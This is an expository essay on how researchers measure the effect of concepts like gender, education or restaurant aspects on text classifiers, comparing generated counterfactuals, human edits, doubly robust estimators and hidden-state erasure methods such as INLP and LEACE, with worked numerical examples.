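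Suppose an editor had only changed "woman" to "man" in her statement. The bachelor's degree and the years of experience would have stayed, and the correct label would still be "potential hire". Editing only the gender cues would miss all of gender's effect on the label for every applicant in the dataset, because no arrow runs from gender to quality. A classifier that had learned the equations perfectly would change its prediction for the structural counterfactual but not for the edited statement, so an auditor who had only the edited statement would report that gender made no difference.

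The same complaint has been made about the biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested their occupation classifiers by swapping the gender of each biography. In a footnote to *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) call the swapped versions flawed because the swap leaves other factors correlated with gender unchanged. This objection fits poorly with the rest of their paper, which defines a counterfactual as identical to the original in everything except one feature. A swap aims at roughly that, and the paper uses the swapped biographies as ground truth despite the flaw. Anyone who presses the objection has to give up that definition, treat the other factors as part of what should change, and say which factors those are. The website is correlated with gender as well as the career, so taken literally the footnote supports the natural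 effect and not the total effect that Toker and colleagues measure.

### How five classifiers responded

Toker and colleagues ran five classifiers on the pairs. They measured each classifier's sensitivity to a concept by adding up the absolute changes in the label probabilities for each pair, then averaging these sums. A complete change from one label to another counts as 2, since one probability falls by 1 and another rises by 1. They also simulated each concept's effect on the correct label. For gender in the job applications, this true effect is 0.369, which would correspond to a new label for about 18% of the applicants.

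The researchers trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on texts from the dataset. Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o received only instructions.

| Classifier | Sensitivity to gender | Sensitivity to education | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.432 | 1.297 | 66% |
| T5 | 0.398 | 1.143 | 70% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.361 | 0.799 | 49% |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.283 | 0.437 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.208 | 0.679 | – |
| True effect on the label | 0.369 | 1.357 | – |

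Qwen-2.5 comes closest to the true effect of gender, but it gets only half the labels right and responds to education far less than it should. Gender affects the label only through education, so a classifier that underestimates education's effect this badly is very unlikely to have reached 0.361 in the right way. It may also have responded to the gender words themselves. The measure ignores direction, so a classifier can also get the right total by changing the wrong applicants' labels or by changing labels in the wrong direction.

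Some of the excess may also come from GPT-4o, which writes each counterfactual from scratch. In one published pair, the only listed change is the applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but in the new version she has also led teams and boosted brand visibility. Neither achievement appears in the original text or in the causal graph. Both formally count toward the total effect, because GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the texts, but they reflect GPT-4o's associations with social class rather than anything the designers chose.

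Such rewriting seems to matter in the nurse interviews. Llama-3.1's sensitivities to the seven concepts there all lie between 0.208 and 0.227, while the true effects range from 0.484 to 1.271. If Llama were responding to the concepts, its sensitivities should vary more. The simplest explanation is that it responds about equally to any rewritten interview, in which case part of every figure in the table above may be a response to new wording.

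Toker and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o and Llama respond weakly to demographic concepts because their developers trained them to. The instructions explicitly told both models to use demographic details, which supports this explanation. But GPT-4o's sensitivity to education is also only half the true effect, and if gender has its effect mainly through education, that alone would roughly halve the model's sensitivity to gender. Training against demographic bias may explain some of the results, but it doesn't fit GPT-4o's sensitivity to race in the nurse interviews, which is 0.724, the highest of the five classifiers and well above the true effect of 0.484.

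### A human check of the pairs

The researchers also asked 13 people to rate 312 pairs of texts on how likely it was that the same person could have written both versions in parallel worlds. The average rating was 4.44 out of 5, and 4.07 for the job applications. Toker and colleagues say this shows that readers see the counterfactuals as realistic variants "differing in only one concept".

That description does not fit the method. In a published pair of nurse interviews, a change from male to female also moves the nurse from psychiatry to intensive care. The invented applicant above changed in education, experience and certificates as well as gender. Strictly, the pairs differ in one concept that the researchers set and in however many others followed from it. The annotators' instructions were more accurate than the summary. They explained that one or more concepts might have changed, and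 they highlighted which. One of the worked examples turned a woman with a doctorate into a man with a bachelor's degree, and gave the pair 5 out of 5. (The dataset's own equations could not produce this pair from a change of gender alone, since being male never lowers an applicant's education.)

So the ratings are evidence that GPT-4o made the listed changes and otherwise kept the person recognisable. Nobody asked the annotators whether the nurse would have worked in intensive care if he had been a woman, and the argument from realism depends on the method getting questions like that right.

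The annotators also checked whether each concept value was stated in the text or could be inferred from it. They found 97.9% of the values in the nurse interviews and all of them in the medical posts, but only 84.7% in the job applications. If GPT-4o leaves a change in education out of an applicant's statement, that change cannot affect a classifier. The prompt told GPT-4o to mention every item explicitly, and it can do so bluntly, as when one applicant introduces herself as "a 41-year-old Black/African American woman". Real applicants mostly reveal such things in other ways, which was the reason for wanting more than an edit of the cues.

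### The graph is an assumption

All of this depends on invented equations. Toker and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs do not perfectly mirror the world, but argue that they don't need to. They aim to measure effects within a classifier and test explanation methods against those effects, and an artificial process is good enough for this, and often necessary.

This is a convincing defence of the benchmark, which uses the pairs to rank explanation methods, because every method faces the same pairs and their origin is fully known. It is a much weaker defence of reading the sensitivities as facts about how a classifier treats men and women, because the effect depends on the process that generates the texts as well as on the classifier. If $+0.4G$ were replaced with $-0.4G$ in the equation for education, an applicant changed from a woman to a man would sometimes lose a degree. A classifier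 that rewards education would then seem to favour women where it had seemed to favour men, even though the classifier itself had not changed. Employment statistics cannot determine the sign, because the same correlations are compatible with several causal graphs.

Defenders of structural counterfactuals can answer that an equation at least makes the assumption explicit, so others can dispute it. Someone who swaps the pronouns and reports the result as what would have happened to a man has also assumed a causal graph, one in which gender influences only the pronouns. This is a fair objection to reporting a swap that way, but it doesn't apply to an auditor who claims only to have measured the response to pronouns.

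Measuring the natural effect doesn't require a causal graph, which is an advantage when nobody knows why the attributes are correlated. But the measurement then includes the influence of correlations that exist only because of how the data was collected, as with the two websites.

### What gender gets charged with

The other criticism applies even if the graph is right. When education changes along with gender, the measure counts the classifier's response to education as part of gender's effect, even if the classifier ignores gendered words, as it does when $a=0$ in the small model.

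People who hold this view can accept the description and deny that it is a fault. If the applicant would have had another degree as a man, and that degree would have led to a better label, then she has a worse label because she is a woman. It makes no difference to her whether the word "woman" itself affected the classifier's output. The total effect is the relevant one for a firm that wants to know which applicants get worse labels from its classifier and why those applicants have the records they have.

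The number can mislead people who treat it as a measure of what the classifier uses. Toker and colleagues rank concepts by the size of their effects, and for GPT-4o on the job applications the top three are work experience, education and race. Certificates and volunteering rank lower, although the equation for quality includes both of them and leaves out race. Race would rank high even if GPT-4o looked only at applicants' degrees, because race influences education in the causal model. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4o judges applicants by their race, though a reader could easily conclude that it does. The ranking also counts the same influence more than once, because a response to education adds to the scores of education, race, gender and age.

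The recorded concept values can be used to separate these causes. In about six out of ten changes of gender, education stays the same, and so does everything that depends on it. If a classifier's output still differs between the two versions of such a statement, the cause must be the gender words or GPT-4o's new wording.

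## The case for holding correlated attributes fixed in the text

When a measured effect combines several attributes, it is hard to decide which of them to change. Lin and colleagues give the example of machine-generated texts that contain factual errors and tend to use inflammatory language. If the measured effect of the errors on readers includes part of the effect of the inflammatory language, a developer can't tell whether to correct the facts, soften the tone or do both.

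The small model shows how much the two remedies can differ. Let $Z$ now stand for a factual error and $W$ for inflammatory language, with the same frequencies as before, so that inflammatory language appears in 80% of the texts with errors and 20% of those without. Suppose an error lowers readers' trust by 1.2 points and inflammatory language has no effect. The natural effect of errors is then a loss of 1.2 points. It is also a loss of 1.2 points if errors have no effect and inflammatory language lowers trust by 2 points, because $0.6\times2=1.2$. Correcting every error would recover all of the lost trust in the first case and none in the second, which matches the isolated effects of 1.2 and 0.

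This argument assumes that the developer can change the facts without changing the tone. If the only practical remedy is to stop training on a website that contains both the facts and the tone, the combined effect is a better guide to what that remedy would do.

### Editing one aspect of a restaurant review

With a classifier, the most direct way to hold the correlates fixed is to edit the text. Abraham and colleagues collected thousands of such edits in CEBaB to compare methods of explaining classifiers. They started with 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants. For each review, they label the opinion of the food, service, ambiance and noise separately as positive, negative or, if the review expresses no opinion, "unknown".

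Each editor received a review, one of the four aspects and a goal, which was to make the opinion of that aspect positive, make it negative or remove it. Everything else was supposed to stay the same. In an example the researchers made up, a reviewer praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. In the edited version, the lobster is terrible, the decor and the waiter are unchanged, and the rating falls from four stars to two.

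The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the opinion of each aspect in every text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the editor's goal. The editors earned 25 cents per text, so the roughly 12,800 edits cost about $3,200.

Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model much smaller than today's, to predict the star rating. They ran it on both texts in each pair and averaged the differences between its predictions. They also averaged the differences between the human ratings. The table shows both averages, in stars.

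| Aspect | Negative to positive: people | BERT | Negative to unknown: people | BERT | Positive to unknown: people | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1.00 | −1.02 | −0.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.79 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.47 | −0.23 |

When the opinion of the food goes from negative to positive, BERT's prediction rises by 1.90 stars on average and people's ratings rise by 1.84. For noise, the figures are 0.75 and 0.72. The ranking of the four aspects by effect size is also the same for BERT as for people, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real-world effects.

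Service seems to be an exception, since BERT responds about 45% more strongly than people do when it goes from bad to good. But BERT responds slightly less than people when an editor removes the opinion of the service. If all the averages in a row came from the same reviews, the effect of going from negative to positive would equal the effect of going from negative to unknown plus the effect of going from unknown to positive. For BERT the sum is $0.89+0.45=1.34$, close to the 1.42 in the table. For people it is $0.91+0.53=1.44$, well above the 0.98 in the table. The human averages must therefore come from different mixes of reviews, which may be why BERT appears to overreact to service.

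The editors also didn't always keep the rest of the review the same. In one pair from a random sample that Abraham and colleagues published, one version begins "We hated our afternoon" and the other "We loved our afternoon". The pair counts as a change in ambiance from negative to unknown, and the rating goes from one star to five. In another, a complaint that a place is "a HOTEL restaurant" becomes a complaint that it is extremely loud, so the edit removes the mention of the hotel as well as adding the noise. The researchers required the labels for the other three aspects to match within a pair, but those labels don't cover hotels or a reviewer's general verdict.

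In 176 cases, two editors received the same review and the same goal, and the ratings of their edited versions mostly differed by no more than one star. That is reassuring for averages over hundreds of pairs, but one star is more than the average effect of noise, so a single pair is weak evidence about a single review.

### Estimating the effect without edits

Editing works for a classifier because we can run the classifier again on the edited text. It helps less when we have only past responses and can't collect new ones. For example, Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, ask whether polite emails get faster replies than rude ones. If the emails have already been sent, a researcher can't change their tone and see how quickly the same people would have replied. An auditor who has a firm's old shortlisting decisions but no access to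 its classifier has much the same problem.

Lin and colleagues estimate the isolated effect from texts and responses as they are. Write $Z$ for the attribute, $R$ for the rest of the text and $Y(z,r)$ for a reader's response to a text with attribute value $z$ and remainder $r$. In this notation, the isolated effect is

$$\tau(P^*)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim P^*}\left[Y(1,R)-Y(0,R)\right],$$

where $P^*$ is the distribution one has chosen for the rest of the text. If $P^*$ is the mix in the whole collection, the method gives each text with the attribute a weight of $1/P(Z=1\mid R)$ and each text without it a weight of $1/P(Z=0\mid R)$. A text counts for more if its attribute value is unusual given everything else in it.

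In the biographies from the small model, women are the subjects of 80% of those that mention patient support and 20% of those that don't. The weights come from these percentages.

| Biography | Share of collection | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, patient support | 40% | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | $a+b$ |
| Woman, no patient support | 10% | 1/0.2 = 5 | $a$ |
| Man, patient support | 10% | 1/0.2 = 5 | $b$ |
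| Man, no patient support | 40% | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 0 |

Multiplying share, weight and score gives $0.5(a+b)+0.5a=a+0.5b$ for the women and $0.5b$ for the men. The difference is $a$, with no edits. The weights make up for the small numbers of men who mention patient support and women who don't.

Real text has no short table like this. Lin and colleagues replace $R$ with a representation, a list of numbers that summarises the rest of the text, and train a classifier to predict the attribute from it. If the predicted probabilities are wrong, the weights are wrong too. They therefore add a second model, $\hat g(z,r)$, which predicts the response. The combined estimator is

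$$\hat\tau=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[\hat g(1,R_j)-\hat g(0,R_j)\right]+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\gamma_i\left[Y_i-\hat g(Z_i,R_i)\right].$$

The $m$ texts in the first sum come from $P^*$, and the $n$ texts in the second are those with known responses. The weight $\hat\gamma_i$ is negative for texts without the attribute. The first sum estimates the effect using the outcome model, and the second corrects that estimate using the model's errors.

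Suppose the outcome model ignores patient support and predicts the average score for each gender. The first sum is then the natural effect, $a+0.6b$. But the model's predictions for women are too low by $0.2b$ when they mention patient support and too high by $0.8b$ when they don't. For men, the predictions are too low by $0.8b$ with a mention and too high by $0.2b$ without one. Weighted as in the table, the errors for each gender lower the estimate by $0.3b$, which brings it back to $a$. If the outcome model is right but the weights are wrong, the model's errors average zero, so the weights make no difference. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust, because it is unbiased if either the outcome model or the weights are correct.

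### What the representation leaves out

Both models use the same representation, so both can fail for the same reason. If the representation leaves out patient support, the estimate has omitted variable bias. The gender classifier gives every subject a 50% probability of being a woman, so every weight is 2, and the outcome model predicts the average for each gender. Neither model then corrects the natural effect. For the classifier with $a=0$ and $b=2$, which ignores pronouns, the estimate would be 1.2 when the isolated effect is 0.

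Lin and colleagues adapt a bound on this bias from earlier work in econometrics:

$$|\text{bias}|\le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D.$$

Here $\sigma^2$, the fidelity metric, is the outcome model's mean squared error, and $\nu^2$, the overlap metric, is the mean squared weight. Lower is better for both. $C_Y$ measures how much the omitted information would improve the predicted responses, and $C_D$ measures how much it would change the weights. The researcher can estimate $\sigma$ and $\nu$ from the data but has to supply $C_Y$ and $C_D$.

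In the example, $\sigma=0.8$ and $\nu=2$. Since we know what is missing, we can also calculate that $C_Y=1$ and $C_D=0.75$. The bound is $0.8\times2\times1\times0.75=1.2$, which equals the bias. An auditor who had never thought of patient support would not know $C_Y$ or $C_D$. Lin and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate by $\sigma\nu$, which here gives $1.2/1.6=0.75$. They call this the robustness value, and it is the size $C_Y C_D$ must reach before the true effect could be zero. To judge whether 0.75 is large, they leave out information they know to be relevant and see how large $C_Y$ and $C_D$ become.

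Adding patient support to the representation reduces $\sigma^2$ from 0.64 to 0, but it raises $\nu^2$, the mean squared weight, from 4 to 6.25, because some biographies now have a weight of 5. Lin and colleagues call this the fidelity–overlap trade-off. $\nu^2$ grows quickly as more attributes are added. With five correlates like patient support, each independent of the others among women and among men, it would be about 366. With ten it would be over 130,000, and a few unusual biographies would determine the result.

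### How well the estimates worked

Lin and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews, in five batches of 1,000. They generated the number of "helpful" votes from ten categories of words, such as internet slang and words about the home, so they knew the true effect of every category. They then treated one category at a time as the attribute and used two to nine of the others to describe the rest of the review.

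When the votes were a linear function of the categories, the estimates generally came closer to the truth as the description covered more categories. Fidelity improved, overlap worsened, and the robustness value rose. The estimates improved little or not at all between two and about five categories. The researchers always added the categories in the same order, and they suspect the early additions had little to do with the votes.

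A nonlinear version showed the other side of the trade-off, because a fuller description of the text made the estimate worse. For internet slang, the robustness value stayed about the same up to six categories, then fell sharply just as the estimate began to move away from the true effect. Overlap became much worse with the ninth category, but the confidence intervals still included the true effect. It is encouraging that the robustness value fell when the estimate started to get worse, since in most applications nobody knows the true effect. Amazon is still an easy test, because the nine categories and the attribute together contain everything that influenced the votes except random noise.

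The other test used posts by Reddit users taking the weight-loss drug semaglutide or tirzepatide, in five batches of 1,012. The attribute was the drug, and the response was whether the user had lost more than 5% of their starting weight. Lin and colleagues took the true effect from a clinical trial that compared 5 mg of tirzepatide with 1 mg of semaglutide. They tried eleven representations of the posts, from word lists to embeddings, which are vectors that a language model computes for a text.

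Almost all the estimates had the same sign as the effect in the trial. But every 95% confidence interval included both zero and the true effect, so none of the estimates could establish that one drug worked better. A representation that combines embeddings with the categories of a word list came closest to the trial result and had one of the two highest robustness values. An embedding from the model MPNet had by far the worst overlap. Compressing it to 200 numbers improved the overlap and brought its estimate inside the trial's confidence interval.

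The researchers then hid the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" and "loss" in the posts. They set $C_Y$ and $C_D$ for the best representation based on the information this removed, and the lower limit of its estimate stayed above zero. They describe the result as robust but noisy, which is fair if "robust" refers only to omitted information. The robustness value does not cover sampling error, which was large enough to make the sign uncertain.

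Comparing the results with the trial is also an odd way to test a theory about the effects of language. The posts report which drug people took, and their wording did not affect anyone's weight. The users chose their own drugs and doses, while the patients in the trial had type 2 diabetes. Agreement with the trial therefore depends on much more than separating one attribute of a text from the rest.

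### There is more than one isolated effect

The choice of $P^*$ made no difference in the original small model, but it does if the classifier adds $c$ extra points when female pronouns and patient support appear together:

$$f=aZ+bW+cZW.$$

Changing a man's pronouns to a woman's now adds $a$ points to a biography that doesn't mention patient support and $a+c$ points to one that does. If a share $p$ of the biographies mentions patient support, the isolated effect is $a+pc$. With $a=c=1$, the isolated effect depends on $P^*$ as follows.

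| Biographies averaged over | Share with patient support | Isolated effect |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 1.5 |
| Women's | 80% | 1.8 |
| Men's | 20% | 1.2 |

Each of these figures is correct. An auditor who swaps the pronouns in every biography gets 1.5, and one who swaps them only in women's biographies gets 1.8. The figure for all biographies is the average of the figures for women's and men's because half of the subjects are women. If $c$ were −2, the effects would be 0 for all biographies, −0.6 for women's and +0.6 for men's. Three auditors could then test the same classifier, hold everything else fixed and disagree about whether it favours women, disfavours them or treats them the same as men.

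Like the natural effect, the isolated effect can therefore change with the collection. With $a=c=1$, in the collection where patient support appears in 55% of women's biographies, the effect averaged over women's biographies is 1.55 instead of 1.8. Holding the correlates fixed removes their own contribution, $b$, but not their influence on how the classifier responds to gender. An auditor should report which texts the average covers, and giving the effect separately for biographies with and without patient support would often be more informative.

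Gui and Veitch average over texts that have the attribute, and they define the attribute more narrowly. They divide an email into what depends only on its tone, what depends only on other things such as the topic, and what depends on both. An apology for a late invoice might belong to the last part, since it requires both a polite writer and a late invoice. They hold this part fixed along with the topic, so the effect of politeness, as they define it, leaves out the apology. They call their definition reasonable but not the only possible one.

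### Combinations that rarely or never occur

The main objection to holding the rest of a text fixed is that it may create texts nobody would write. Lin and colleagues worried about this with optimism without positive emotion, and it applies to pronouns too. If we give male pronouns to the biography of a woman who attended a women's college, it describes a kind of person who may never appear in the classifier's training data.

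For estimates without edits, this is a mathematical problem. The weights contain $1/P(Z=1\mid R)$ and $1/P(Z=0\mid R)$, so both probabilities must be greater than zero for every version of the rest of the text that one averages over, a requirement called the overlap condition. If no man's biography mentions a women's college, the data hold no information about how the classifier would respond to one that did.

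*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that overlap is a demanding condition when there are many attributes. Estimators like the doubly robust one need a stricter version, in which the probabilities stay between some $\eta$ and $1-\eta$. No classifier can then predict the attribute from the rest of the text with accuracy above $1-\eta$. If a classifier can tell a subject's gender from the rest of a biography 95% of the time, $\eta$ is at most 0.05 and some biographies will have weights of about 20 or more. Most of the attributes also have to be nearly balanced between the groups, unless they are strongly correlated with each other. Researchers usually add attributes to avoid missing a confounder, but each addition makes overlap harder to satisfy, as the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also points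 out.

Averaging only over the texts that have the attribute relaxes the requirement. When comparing women's biographies with men's, every kind of woman's biography then needs a male counterpart, but not the reverse. Lin and colleagues averaged this way for the Reddit posts.

They also argue that overlap is a reasonable assumption in practice because every representation omits some information, so it can't completely determine the attribute. This is true but not very comforting, since the omitted information is also the source of the bias.

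Gui and Veitch try to adjust for less than the whole text without biasing the estimate. The tone of an email is part of its text, so anyone who adjusts for the whole text can predict the tone perfectly and has no overlap. They instead train a language model to predict the response to each email if it is polite and the response if it is rude, and adjust for those two numbers. In the original small model, the numbers for a biography would be $a+bW$ and $bW$. As long as $b$ isn't zero, one can work out from these whether the biography mentions patient support, but not which pronouns it uses. If $b$ is zero, patient support doesn't affect the score and doesn't need adjusting for.

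In their experiments, this gave less biased estimates than using the predicted responses alone, which produced confidence intervals that almost never included the true effect. The method does not help if the attributes that affect the response also determine the tone. If every biography that mentions patient support is about a woman, and every other biography is about a man, no summary can separate the effect of gender from the effect of mentioning patient support.

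An auditor who can run the classifier avoids the statistical difficulty, because she can write the missing biography and see its score. One can still object that the score means little. Suppose gender and patient support always went together in training. A classifier with $a=2$ and $b=0$ would then give every training text the same score as one with $a=0$ and $b=2$, and the data would give no reason to prefer either. Training might have produced one rather than the other by accident, and the effect of an edit would depend on which one it produced.

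But the accident matters if the classifier later scores a man who works in patient support. One of the two classifiers would give him 0 points and the other 2, and only an unfamiliar biography could have revealed the difference. If such men never apply, the difference doesn't matter.

CEBaB gives little evidence on how classifiers handle unfamiliar edits. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT on 1,755 texts, one from each group of an original review and its edited versions. The groups average between six and seven texts, so most of the training texts were probably edits. BERT had already seen many edited reviews like those in the test, and a classifier trained only on unedited reviews might respond less sensibly.

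An audit for discrimination should pay particular attention to people with rare combinations of attributes, such as the men who mention patient support, who make up 10% of the biographies in the small model. Combinations that can't occur can be left out of $P^*$, but the result then covers only the biographies that could plausibly belong to either a man or a woman. This may exclude many of the people the recruiting firm wanted to know about.

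## The case for changing the hidden state instead of the text

The objection about impossible texts arises only because someone has to write them. For some concepts this is easy. A program can delete the adjectives from a product review, so that "It's a lovely table" becomes "It's a table". But it can't delete the review's topic. Changing the topic would mean rewriting the whole review, as Feder and colleagues point out in *CausaLM*. They mention that the writing style of a clinical note is also hard to change by hand.

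One can always change the numbers in a hidden state. An auditor who wants to know how a classifier would treat a male graduate of a women's college can run the encoder on a woman's biography and alter the resulting vector instead of writing the man's biography. Lemberger and Saillenfest recommend this when editing the text would be meaningless or too expensive.

The argument that realistic texts are too expensive to produce is weaker than it was. In 2021, Feder and colleagues thought it was still too hard to generate them on demand, but Toker and colleagues have since had GPT-4o write thousands. The argument that some texts are impossible to write realistically still stands, but changing the hidden state may not solve that problem. A vector for the male graduate of a women's college is easy to compute, but it may not resemble the vector of any real text. The classifier's response to it could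 then be as uninformative as its response to a strange biography.

The other attraction is that the text doesn't change, so Nancy Lee's biography still mentions Lehigh University and the diabetes patients while the auditor alters the hidden state. This suggests that these correlates are held fixed, but that is true in the relevant sense only if the information about them survives in the altered vector, because the classifier's last layers receive that vector and not the text. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) describes the ideal as an intervention that "only erases the target concept and keeps everything else fixed". The methods below differ in how much they do to preserve the information about the correlates.

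### Training an encoder to lose the adjectives

Feder and colleagues introduce their method with a classifier that labels news articles as positive or negative. They suppose that its predictions depend on the adjectives, and give the example of an opinion piece that calls Donald Trump's performance in a speech "masterful" and Trump himself "petty" and "vindictive". But a commentator's adjectives depend on which politician the article is about. Because the politician is a clue to the adjectives, an encoder that has to stop representing adjectives may also stop representing the politician.

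Suppose the classifier ignores adjectives and gives articles about one politician a 0.3 probability of being positive and articles about another 0.7. If the new encoder has lost both the adjectives and the politician, a classifier that uses it can do no better than give every article 0.5. The probabilities of "positive" and "negative" then each change by 0.2, so Feder and colleagues would report that adjectives have an effect of 0.4 when they have none.

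Their remedy is to name the politician as a control concept, which the encoder must keep. They start with BERT, which has already learned to fill in masked words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. They continue its training with two more classifiers attached, one for the concept they want to remove and one for the control concept. The encoder's parameters change so as to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{words}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sentences}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{control}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}},$$

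where each term measures the errors on one task and $\lambda$ is a weight. The minus sign rewards the encoder when the concept classifier makes errors. The concept classifier meanwhile learns to make fewer of them, so the encoder has to hide the concept from an opponent that keeps improving. For adjectives, the opponent's task is to tell whether a masked word was an adjective. The control classifier might predict the politician's orientation, and the encoder gains when it succeeds.

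The product and film reviews don't mention politicians, so the control task in those experiments is to identify the parts of speech of all the other words. When gender is the concept, race is the control, and vice versa.

Only the control concepts have their own loss terms to encourage the encoder to keep them, and even these terms don't guarantee that it will. The two original training tasks encourage the encoder to keep what is generally useful for predicting text, but we can only assume that it keeps anything else. An auditor studying the biographies could name specialism as a control, but she would still have to think of education, honours and writing style.

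Adding a second control can show how much the first one missed. Feder and colleagues measured the effect of the topic of films on a film-review classifier, controlling first for one related topic and then for two. With the second control, the estimate fell from 0.207 to 0.190 in one version of the data and from 0.260 to 0.247 in another. They suggest that the first estimates included some influence from related topics. But in the version with the strongest correlation between topic and label, the estimate rose slightly, from 0.605 to 0.607. Because the true effect is unknown, these figures can't show that two controls are enough.

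The last step also assumes that retraining a classifier without the concept doesn't change how it uses the remaining information. Feder and colleagues train one classifier on the original encoder and another on the altered encoder, then compare their outputs for the same text. The second classifier never had access to the concept and may have learned to rely on other clues instead. Belrose and colleagues found signs of such substitution with their own method. After they erased gender from BERT's hidden states for the biographies, the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the altered states. An auditor who wants to know what the original classifier relies on should therefore give it the altered hidden states, which CausaLM does not do.

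### Projecting out one classifier after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, alter the vectors and leave the encoder alone. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, consists of a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the hidden states.
2. Remove from every hidden state its component along the classifier's weights, so that this classifier gives the same answer for all of them.
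3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until none can do better than guessing the more common value.

An invented example shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, neither of which stands for a recognisable attribute. Half of the biographies are about women, with hidden states that average $(1, 0)$, and half are about men, with hidden states that average $(-1, 0)$. Within each gender, the two numbers are normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5, so $h_1$ tends to be higher when $h_2$ is higher.

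The best linear classifier computes $h_1 - 0.5h_2$ and predicts a woman if the result is positive. It is right 88% of the time. If Nancy Lee's biography has the vector $(2, 1)$, removing the component along the weights $(1, -0.5)$ gives

$$(2,\,1) - \frac{2 - 0.5}{1 + 0.25}\,(1,\,-0.5) = (0.8,\;1.6).$$

The women's average is now $(0.2, 0.4)$ and the men's is $(-0.2, -0.4)$. A new classifier can still predict gender 65% of the time, so a second round is necessary. Because there were only two dimensions, the second round leaves every biography with the vector $(0, 0)$.

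Real hidden states have hundreds of dimensions, but the losses add up there too. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 rounds on BERT's vectors for the biographies. They show that each round removes as little as possible, measured by distance, while disabling its classifier. However, no step specifies an attribute to preserve. The method keeps the part of the vector at right angles to all the classifiers' weights, and one has to assume that the correlated attributes are in that part.

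The method protects only against linear classifiers. In a test on word vectors, 35 rounds of the method reduced the accuracy of a linear gender classifier from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network could still recover gender 85% of the time. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this, because they designed the method for networks whose last layer is linear. If an auditor uses it in an earlier layer, the later layers may recover the concept.

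*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' averages, removes gender information about as well as 35 rounds and changes fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. In the small example, this projection turns $(2, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$, which removes $h_1$ and leaves $h_2$ unchanged.

### Removing the covariance in one step

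Belrose and colleagues prove that one projection can be enough to keep linear classifiers from predicting a concept such as gender. A linear classifier's average output for a group is its output for the group's average vector. If women and men have the same average vector, every linear classifier gives them the same average output. No linear classifier can then predict gender better than a constant guess, at least by the usual convex measures of error. Conversely, if no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, the two average vectors must be equal. The averages are equal exactly when every number in the hidden state has zero covariance with gender.

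Many linear edits achieve this. LEACE, which is short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least on average. For a concept with two values, the general formula simplifies to

$$r(\mathbf{h}) = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{s}^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu})}{\mathbf{s}^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{s}}\;\mathbf{s}.$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average hidden state, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states (assumed invertible), and $\mathbf{s}$ is their covariance with the concept, which points from one group's average towards the other's. The fraction is a linear score for how female the vector looks. LEACE moves the vector along $\mathbf{s}$ until the score is zero, which takes a single step and doesn't require training any classifiers.

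For Nancy Lee's vector, the score is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$. LEACE subtracts this from $h_1$, so $(2, 1)$ becomes $(0.5, 1)$. This keeps the part of $h_1$ that one would predict from $h_2$ without knowing the subject's gender. The table compares the three methods on this example, and its last column shows the average squared distance that the vectors move.

| Method | Nancy Lee's vector | Can a linear classifier still predict gender? | Average squared edit |
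|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection, one round | (0.8, 1.6) | yes | 1.4 |
| Nullspace projection, two rounds | (0, 0) | no | 3 |
| Projection along the difference in averages | (0, 1) | no | 2 |
| LEACE | (0.5, 1) | no | 1.75 |

The choice of erasure method can change what researchers conclude about a model. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech from BERT, one layer at a time, to see how much worse it became at filling in masked words. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions from the hidden states, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing the most common one. LEACE, a newer method, removed 17. The damage was greatest at layer 6 with nullspace projection and at layer 11 with LEACE. If the LEACE result is correct, an auditor who had used only nullspace projection would have looked for BERT's reliance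 on parts of speech in the wrong layer.

They also erased parts of speech from every layer of larger language models. The layers have to be edited in order, because an edit to one changes what the next receives. They fitted LEACE to the first layer and applied it, then ran the model on to the second layer and did the same there, and so on. For Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. It rose to 3.24 with SAL, an earlier method that doesn't minimise the edit. Erasing a random part of the same size from the hidden states had no visible effect.

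SAL and LEACE both remove all the linear information about parts of speech, so the extra damage from SAL must come from something else it changes. Belrose and colleagues are right to conclude that SAL alone would have overestimated the effect. But the damage from LEACE may not come only from the loss of parts of speech either, because even the smallest edit that removes a concept may remove other things.

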